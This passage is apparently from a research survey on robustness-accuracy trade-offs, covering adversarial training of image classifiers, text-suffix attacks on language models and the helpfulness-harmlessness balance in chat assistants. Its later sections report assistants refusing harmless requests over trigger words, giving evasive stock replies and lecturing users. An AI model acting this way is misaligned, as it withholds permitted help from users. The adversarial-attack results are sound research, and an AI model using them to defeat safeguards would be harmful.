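The construction is valid for any separated distribution, but Yang and colleagues measured only a sample, which can be misleading. Suppose 50,000 examples are drawn from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues define, each with 10,000 weak features. Any two examples will differ widely in at least one of those features by chance. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with different labels is more than 4 apart, while the adversary's limit is 0.06. Relative to the attack, this sample is better separated than any dataset in the table, but no classifier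 for the distribution can be both very accurate and robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements "do not imply perfect distributional accuracy and robustness". To conclude that a robust and accurate classifier exists for all images, they have to assume that the sample represents the whole distribution. They also expected near-perfect scores to be possible on the existing test sets, and showed this by training networks on the test images. One such network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

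That result shows that a standard network can be accurate and robust around those particular images. It isn't evidence about new images, because a flexible enough classifier could also memorise a sample from the proof's invented distribution in which the classes are separated.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes overlap because some pictures have no certain label. A photograph of the back of a dog may look just like one of a cat. Even the best possible classifier therefore makes some mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness raises this error because the classifier has to give each picture and slightly altered versions of it the same label, which makes the classes overlap more.

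Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which one can prove that no allowed change will cause a mistake. Zhang and Sun estimated an upper limit of 67.49% for it on CIFAR-10, and the best certified result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%. But like the opposite conclusion, their limit depends on extrapolation, because they had to estimate the data distribution from a finite dataset.

Even where classes overlap, making a classifier robust to small enough attacks may reduce its accuracy only slightly. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most accurate boundary between two classes with the most robust one. It allows boundaries of any shape and assumes that the distribution is well behaved near the most accurate boundary. If the adversary can move an input by at most ε, the two boundaries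 are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε when the most accurate boundary is smooth. The robust boundary therefore approaches the most accurate one as attacks get weaker.

Morris and colleagues describe the older theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers, including flexible ones. It may not hold against a weaker adversary, though, since it applies only to attacks of at least 2η. Nobody knows the constants in the new bounds for photographs, so we can't use them to tell whether 0.031 is a small attack. The finite-data version also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

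### When the attack changes the right answer

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, which makes sense only if the altered image still deserves that label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds on MNIST. They altered digits by algorithm or by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had forty people label the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images altered by algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand.

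The researchers showed the same images to a classifier with a certified defence. Its developers had proved that it would keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the algorithm's images, but its answers matched people's labels for only 63% of them and for 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people saw a different digit.

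Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance because the classifier ignores changes that matter. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the opposite failure, excessive sensitivity to changes that don't matter. Defending against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance worse. On a small set of images where changes of up to 0.3 had altered people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. This problem doesn't show up in ordinary test scores because MNIST contains few such images.

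The conflict arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Replacing a small bird with a pineapple can change a photograph by the same distance as adding faint noise across the whole image. Any single limit on distance will therefore exclude some harmless changes or include some that alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always matches people's judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. The trade-off between the two failures is therefore fundamental given a simple distance measure, but a better definition of a harmless change could reduce it.

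It is less clear how much this matters at the usual limit for photographs, 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54/255, so a classifier that used the label of the nearest training image would keep its label for a training image through any change smaller than 27/255. It could therefore keep its label after a change of 25/255 that led people to choose a different one. The classes as people see them are evidently closer together than the distances between training images suggest. But Tramèr and colleagues give no example of a changed label at 8/255.

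Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed the definition of robust error used in training. Let P(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for picture x, and let Q(x′) be the model's probabilities for an altered picture x′. The two definitions take the largest difference over all allowed changes:

usual error: the difference between P(x) and Q(x′)

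new error: the difference between P(x′) and Q(x′)

Suppose one picture has a 90% chance of being a cat and a nearby picture has a 70% chance. Under the usual definition of robustness, the model should give the second picture 90% when training starts from the first, but should give the first 70% when training starts from the second. Training therefore tends to smooth out real differences. Under the new definition, the model should give the first picture 90% and the second 70%. A model that outputs the true probabilities then has no error, so robustness and accuracy are compatible by definition.

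In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities for altered pictures, so Pang and colleagues kept the usual comparison but measured the difference by squared error, which limits how large the new error can be. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their best version raised robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.6% with no loss of standard accuracy. This shows that the previous training loss was not the best available, but it is weaker evidence for the new definition, because the method still compares the altered picture with the original's label.

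They also used the usual test of robust accuracy, since they assumed that the most likely label stays the same within the attack limit. They expect a trade-off to remain when training data are limited.

### TRADES, a method with a dial

A widely used training method has the trade-off in its name. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES after splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts:

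robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an adversary can push across its decision boundary. For example, one TRADES classifier had a standard accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Its natural error was therefore 15.1% and its boundary error 28.3%, which add up to a robust error of 43.4%.

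This equation holds for every classifier, including one for which both parts are zero, so it doesn't imply that reducing one part increases the other. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a line is divided into stripes as wide as the attack limit, with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an adversary can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust error of only 50%. In this example, however, the attack also changes the true label, so the perfect classifier's correct answers are counted as errors.

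The constant classifier does well here because its predictions never change. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) treats the stability of predictions and their accuracy under disturbance as separate measures, and notes that when accuracy is below one half, making predictions more stable lowers accuracy under disturbance.

TRADES trains a network to minimise

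classification loss + β × instability.

The classification loss is a smooth measure of how wrong the network is on ordinary inputs. Instability is the most that the network's prediction can change when an input is altered within the allowed limits. The developer chooses β, and a higher β puts more weight on stability. Zhang and colleagues found that raising β lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and wrote that this "verifies our theory" of the trade-off.

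But a weight like β produces a trade-off almost automatically. As with any weighted sum, if training finds the true minimum, raising β can never lower the classification loss or increase the instability on the training data. Changing β has no effect only if a single classifier the network can represent minimises both terms, which depends on the network and the data. The falling curve describes what TRADES can reach with a particular network and dataset, and another network might do better on both measures.

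Later experiments with the same dial produced different patterns. The attacks differ between studies, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Task and network | Change in β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 to 5 | 87.0% to 81.7% | 44.7% to 50.6% |
| MNIST, small network (Yang and colleagues) | 1 to 6 | 99.3% to 97.5% | 96.6% to 93.7% |
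| MNIST, larger network (Yang and colleagues) | 1 to 6 | 99.6% to 99.6% | 98.1% to 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network and a million generated images (Pang and colleagues) | 4 to 6 | 87.9% to 86.6% | 61.1% to 60.8% |

Only the first row shows the expected trade-off. On MNIST, raising β made the small network worse on both measures, but made the larger one more robust without lowering its standard accuracy. In the last row, the higher setting lowered standard accuracy by more than a point without improving robustness, and the small drop in robust accuracy is within the variation between runs. The trade-off reappeared at lower settings, where a β of 2 gave 89.3% standard and 60.1% robust accuracy. A setting like β may therefore still be useful after a method improves, but the trade-off curve measured at one time isn't a fundamental limit set by the images.

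### From existence to learning

If a robust and accurate classifier exists for photographs, training has not yet produced it. To see where training fails, Yang and colleagues compared results on training and test images. The standard accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.8% on training images to 83.5% on test images, while its robust accuracy fell from about 93% to 43.5%. The network was accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

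Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to help it handle new inputs. On SVHN, using TRADES with a β of 3, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so part of the original loss of accuracy was incidental. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell slightly with plain adversarial training. They concluded that current training methods cause the trade-off, and called for better architectures and better ways of generalising to new images.

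*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation. A robust classifier exists when classes are separated, but a network of practical size may be too small to represent it. A ReLU network, a common type that replaces negative values with zero between layers, needs roughly N × d adjustable numbers to fit N training examples with d features each. To be robust on new examples, it may need a number that grows exponentially with d. This can happen even when a straight boundary separates the classes, which makes ordinary classification easy.

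The difference between these two requirements fits what Yang and colleagues observed, including the near-perfect scores of networks that had trained on the test images. But Li and colleagues proved only that some separated tasks require enormous networks in the worst case, and recognising photographs may not be one of those tasks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, but real pictures may vary in far fewer independent ways. If they vary in only k ways, the required size is exponential in k rather than in 3,072, and whether a network that large is practical depends on k. Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that low robust accuracy on new images is due to the limits of practical networks, not to the training algorithms.

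Both groups agree that separated classes allow a classifier with no trade-off, but they disagree about whether training methods or network size is the main obstacle to learning one. Bunzel measured a gap of about eight points between robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and ordinary ones of the same architecture, which is compatible with either explanation. If training methods are the main obstacle, better ones should narrow the gap without a much larger network. If network size is the obstacle, better training will stop helping at some point, and further progress will depend on how quickly the required size grows.

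## Adding data and computation: how far robust training improves

One way to find out what makes robustness hard to learn is to add data or computation and see whether the loss shrinks. If it does, the trade-off was fundamental only relative to the original amount of data and computation. The kind of attack has to stay the same throughout the test. Except where noted, the adversary below may change every feature or colour value by up to a set amount, which for CIFAR-10 is the usual 8/255.

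### Robust learning from few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require many more training examples than accuracy. In their invented task, each feature follows a bell curve centred on some value for the first class and on its negative for the second, and the learner doesn't know these values.

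Suppose there are 10,000 features, each feature's centre is +1 or −1, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can take one example of the first class and use its feature values as weights. To classify a new example, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum. The total averages 10,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

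An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 pushes every feature against the sign of its weight, so the noise no longer cancels. The attack lowers the total by 0.5 times the combined size of all the weights, or about 20,000, and the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to 1. The same attack lowers the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier still works.

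Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has this problem when there are enough features. In a version of the task where one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, the number needed for robustness lies between

c × ε²√d / log d and c′ × ε²√d,

where d is the number of features, ε is the attack limit, and c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower figure, robust accuracy is expected to be about 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Unlimited computing power doesn't help. The conflict is fundamental given the number of examples and incidental given the data distribution, since a robust and accurate classifier exists and enough examples reveal it.

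The gap can disappear for other distributions. In a second task, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier can round each one before using it. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed on that dataset. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

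Two general results about how much data robustness can require are consistent, though they seem to disagree. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. With 2^d candidates, that is about d examples. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks that require exponentially many. Each input has one tiny feature whose sign gives the label, and several large features that determine the label through an arbitrary rule. An adversary can erase the tiny feature, so the learner has to learn the rule. With 16 large features there are 65,536 combinations, and a learner with 1,000 examples has to guess the label for nearly all of them. This fits the first result because there are 2^65,536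 possible rules, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 65,536.

Prach and Lampert also looked for this pattern in photographs. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained, using patterns too faint for a robust classifier to rely on. They then trained robust classifiers on samples of different sizes, with total computation held fixed. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, whereas extra computation on the same data helped less and less. Unlike the usual adversary, theirs had a limit of 36/255 on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change.

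### Why correct extra information can hurt

These results concern robust accuracy. Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is more surprising because the altered training images still have the right labels. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, reproduced this loss in a task of predicting a number y from a number x. Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and y equals x apart from some noise. An adversary may move x slightly in either direction, but the correct y stays the same. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, and it is both accurate and robust.

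With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line that is right at nearly every input that occurs, including whole numbers missing from the sample. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each example, and the resulting curve is more complicated and wrong at the missing numbers. With 25,000 examples, the sample contains every whole number, and robust training comes close to the true staircase and has a lower error than ordinary training. Neither a limited model nor a failure of optimisation explains robust training's higher error with 40 examples, because the model could represent the true function and training reliably found the best fit to the data.

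*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example. Suppose y depends on two features with true weights of 1 and 0, and the learner always picks the smallest weights that fit its data. With no relevant data, it picks 0 and 0. It then receives one correct example, in which both features are 1 and y is 1, and picks ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is further away. The average squared error rises if the second feature's average square is more than three times the first's. A correct example can therefore increase error, because picking the smallest weights gives some weight to a feature whose true weight is 0.

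Robust self-training reduces this problem with unlabelled data, which are usually cheap. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large number of new inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

In the staircase task, the straight line gives good values at the missing whole numbers, and 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the loss. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes all of the loss. The robust model's standard error is then no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

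On CIFAR-10, the method removed less than half of the loss.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Without the extra images, robust training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, robust self-training scored 4.6 points below an ordinary model that had the same images. The gap from the first row is smaller, at 3.4 points, because that model was trained without the extra images, which also help ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images, and suggested that it would vanish with enough of them. That is an extrapolation, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled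 training images.

Robust training against another kind of attack caused no loss of standard accuracy to begin with. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size, robust training raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### When computation is the obstacle

A learner may have enough data to identify a robust classifier and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues showed this on an artificial task for algorithms that learn from statistical averages. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan use cryptography to extend the result to all efficient algorithms.

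The starting point is an earlier example in which every input is a string of bits and the first bit gives the label. For one class, the remaining bits are random. For the other, they come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit. If an adversary overwrites that bit, the classifier has to tell the two kinds of string apart. Anyone with the generator's secret key can do this efficiently, so an efficient robust classifier exists. But no efficient algorithm can learn one from examples, because that would mean breaking the generator.

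The original classifier could tolerate only a few altered bits. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan added error-correcting codes, which let a robust classifier tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist, but every one is too slow to use.

They then proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn can be used to build cryptography. They would be very surprised if natural tasks such as recognising images provided a new source of cryptography. They tentatively conclude that if efficient robust image classifiers exist, there is also an efficient way to learn them, which nobody has found yet.

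This argument doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss, because it applies only to tasks where no efficient learner can beat chance under attack. If efficient learners could reach at most 75% robust accuracy on a task, the argument wouldn't apply, and the task wouldn't have to yield any cryptography.

### A forecast for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much each extra unit of data and computation improves robustness. They used TRADES to train eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million images from image generators run at seven levels of quality. Training attacked every image in ten steps, so each round took about nine times as much computation as usual.

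For artificial images as good as real ones, the results fit the formula

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of training images. The loss combines errors on ordinary test images with instability under attack. Doubling the size of the network reduces the first term by about 15%, and doubling the data does the same to the second. Neither affects the final 0.48. The researchers converted loss into robust accuracy with a straight line:

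robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With unlimited resources the loss would be 0.48, and robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

Guided by these fits, the researchers trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record, and 93.7% standard accuracy. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' network had scored 47% on robust accuracy and about 87% on standard accuracy. Both measures had improved a lot since then, though methods had changed as well as the amount of data and computation. Part of the earlier shortfall came from using computation inefficiently. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher by training on more images.

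The 2024 record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which is about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. According to the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with about three trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

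An extrapolation this long is weak evidence for the exact figures. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimate assumes about four billion times as many. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets of images left out of the fitting, and the networks designed using it beat the old record, but these checks used computing budgets close to the original range.

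The plateau also depends on the fitted formula. The table shows the accuracy that the researchers' fits give with unlimited resources, using the same straight line to convert from loss.

| Formula | Training images | Lowest loss | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | As good as real ones | 0.48 | 90% |
| Alternative | As good as real ones | 0.52 | 87% |
| Main | From one of the best generators | 0.56 | 84% |
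| Alternative | From one of the best generators | 0.55 | 85% |

A third fit was a simple power law, which has no plateau. For images from the same generator, it gives a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, already below the supposed minimum of 0.56. The experiments alone therefore can't establish that there is a plateau. The line that converts loss to accuracy also can't hold indefinitely, because it gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34. There is much stronger evidence that scaling up this method brings slow and shrinking gains.

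Every fit also describes a single training method, and a better method would have different constants. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, improved the method without adding data. They noticed that for images near the decision boundary, the strength of the training attack barely affected robustness but did affect standard accuracy. They therefore weakened the attack on those images and added a term that encourages the network's outputs to change gradually between altered versions of an image. With a small network on CIFAR-10, they reached 82.8% standard and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the strongest recent alternative. The gains were under one percentage point, but both measures rose, so the alternative was inside the Pareto frontier. The public leaderboard has shown no large jump since 2024 either, as the latest CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel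 collected in 2026 for the usual attack are from 2024.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau came partly from the test. Their record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label these images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. The others showed no clear object.

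Tramèr and colleagues had found that larger changes could alter what people see, but gave no example at 8/255. These images show that changes within 8/255 can do so too. Perfect robust accuracy at this limit is therefore not a sensible goal, no matter how much data or computation one adds.

The invalid images account for about 28% of the record network's errors. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, compared with an estimate of about 96% for people. Most of its errors were therefore on images that people could still label correctly.

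The researchers estimate that people would correctly label 90.5% of all the attacked images, close to the 90% plateau in their main forecast. They treat the agreement as support for a limit, but it may be partly a coincidence. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. People misread more than a tenth of the other 2,629 before any attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack was designed to fool this particular network, and attacking another network would have produced different images. Three colleagues and one language model are enough to show that invalid images exist, but the exact share of invalid images remains uncertain.

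### Other models and other attacks

The value of extra data or a larger network varies by setting. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success rates were 3.2% lower with ten times as much data and 13.4% lower with a network ten times as large. Prach and Lampert had found data to be the main factor, but they held the rest of the training nearly constant, while Zimmerli and colleagues compared models that also differed in how their developers had trained them. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more data.

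*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks that add a short string of text to the end of a language model's input. It tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. It counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before the attack, so that errors due to a lack of ability were not counted as a lack of robustness.

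Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the film review task, the success rate of the main attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, one model was more than 50 times larger than another but easier to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

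Howe and colleagues also found that whenever the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they studied. The advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually favour the defender, but that is another extrapolation.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same spam data and fixes the strength of the attack. The computation needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplied the computation for the defence by about 1.5, while the computation for the original training doubled. As a share of the original training computation, the defence fell from about 0.3% for the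 smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The total still rose with model size, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more computation to defend. In Leike's terms, these figures measure the resources used in development, not lost performance.

Robust training takes little computation only when the defender trains against the right attack. In the same study, models trained on random strings of text never reached the 10% target against the stronger attack, whatever their size.

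Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests this on models that read both text and images, and finds large gains in robustness from relatively little extra computation. The gains depend on earlier training that lets the model apply its safety instructions to attacked inputs. The paper also cites evidence that longer reasoning can make attacks more dangerous when the attacker can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

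## Changing the method: helpful and harmless assistants

Extra data and computation can show whether a trade-off comes from a shortage of resources, and a new training method can show whether it comes from how developers use them. If the new method beats the old one on both safety and helpfulness, using the same measures for both, at least part of the old loss was incidental. That comparison is hard to make for chat assistants, because developers have changed their training methods several times since 2022 and have often changed what they mean by "helpful" or "harmless" as well.

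### How assistants became evasive

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic to train such an assistant. Paid workers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. For RLHF, the researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores a response by how likely people are to prefer it. In the second set of conversations, they treated the response the workers had not chosen as the better one.

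The two sets of choices conflicted. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so each model must have learned something systematically wrong for the other set. That makes sense if the first set mostly rewards doing what the user asks and the second mostly rewards declining.

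A preference model trained on both sets could still do well on both. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest that it first identifies the kind of request and then scores the responses accordingly. Larger models were better at this. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Much of the conflict therefore depended on how well the model could tell requests apart. Learning several things at once was not enough to cause it, since large preference models also learned to judge summaries without getting worse at anything else.

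Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was enough to score highly on harmlessness, and it is much easier to learn than being helpful. The workers had also steered each conversation towards the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

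The researchers partly fixed the evasiveness by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that workers choose the best response in future. Part of the trade-off had come from an instruction to the workers that was easy to change.

### Constitutional AI

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model. The model followed 16 short written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. The first stage of training teaches by example:

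1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harm, often harmfully.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They do this four times for each prompt.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, the criticism points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the rewritten answer advises against it.

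The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. Another model reads both answers and estimates which one better fits a randomly chosen principle.
3. The researchers train a preference model on these judgements, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and use its scores as the reward.

Workers then compared assistants with 52 billion parameters at several points in their training. The constitutional assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human judgements, and they were almost never evasive. All the assistants were trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning, so the comparison was fairly well controlled.

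However, the researchers had also changed the test, telling workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Both kinds of assistant were judged this way, but the older kind had been trained on data collected when a bare refusal counted as good behaviour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the older kind's harmlessness score. Training with the older method on new human judgements, collected under the new instruction, might have improved the results just as much. In that case, the earlier trade-off would still have been partly incidental, but some of the improvement that the paper attributes to the constitution would be due to better instructions.

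Assistants trained too much with the new method became harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Refusals triggered by a word

Researchers began to study over-refusal in its own right. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running Python program. A model may refuse because the request contains the word "kill" and the name of an animal.

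Such a refusal is a classification error. Nobody thinks that stopping a program is wrong, and the request contains enough information for the model to recognise that it is harmless. Since the refusal protects no one, a model that learns to recognise the request becomes more helpful without becoming less safe. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as values only when helping carries some real risk, as it does when the answer to a request has both good and bad uses.

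Two widely used tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure a model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. XSTest pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that look unsafe. A model that answers everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a harmful way.

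Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models that anyone can download, using other language models as judges. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
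| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Their introduction says that safety training creates a "fundamental tradeoff" between the two errors, but the table doesn't support that description. Qwen-2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model than Llama-3-8B, did better on both measures, so Llama's low rate of harmful answers evidently didn't require refusing 11% of harmless requests. Airavata-7B did worse than Llama on both.

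The correlation between the two rates across all 21 models was −0.03. Like other comparisons between finished models, it can't show what any one model would lose if its developers made it stricter. Harmful answers are also harder to measure than refusals, because the two judges often disagreed about them, and a fixed list of harmful requests is a weaker test than an attacker who adapts.

Some refusals in the study were clearly reactions to single words. When one user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish and loved their people, Llama-3-8B declined to give a response that might seem discriminatory.

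Newer models make fewer of these mistakes on the older tests. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that three of five models refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts they received, and that no prompt from XSTest or OR-Bench made all five refuse. People in its user study also disagreed with many of the tests' labels. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 5,914 harmless prompts from such tests, gave them to six models, and found the classic tests close to saturated, meaning they no longer reveal much difference between models. The improvement would be expected if the errors came from poor classification, but also if developers had trained on similar prompts, so newer models may still over-refuse in ways the old tests miss.

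Counting refusals also hides how much a response helps. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale instead. Level 1 is a direct answer, and level 2 is a partial answer or a refusal with a useful alternative. At level 5, the model also refuses safe requests on related subjects, lectures the user or ends the conversation.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

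OpenAI changed its training to encourage responses between full compliance and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Relying on wording can therefore make a model too permissive as well as too strict.

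The new method, called safe completion, rewards each response according to the formula

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the response keeps to OpenAI's content policy. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. But the formula doesn't completely remove the trade-off. A very helpful answer that slightly broke the policy, scoring 1 and 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat all three.

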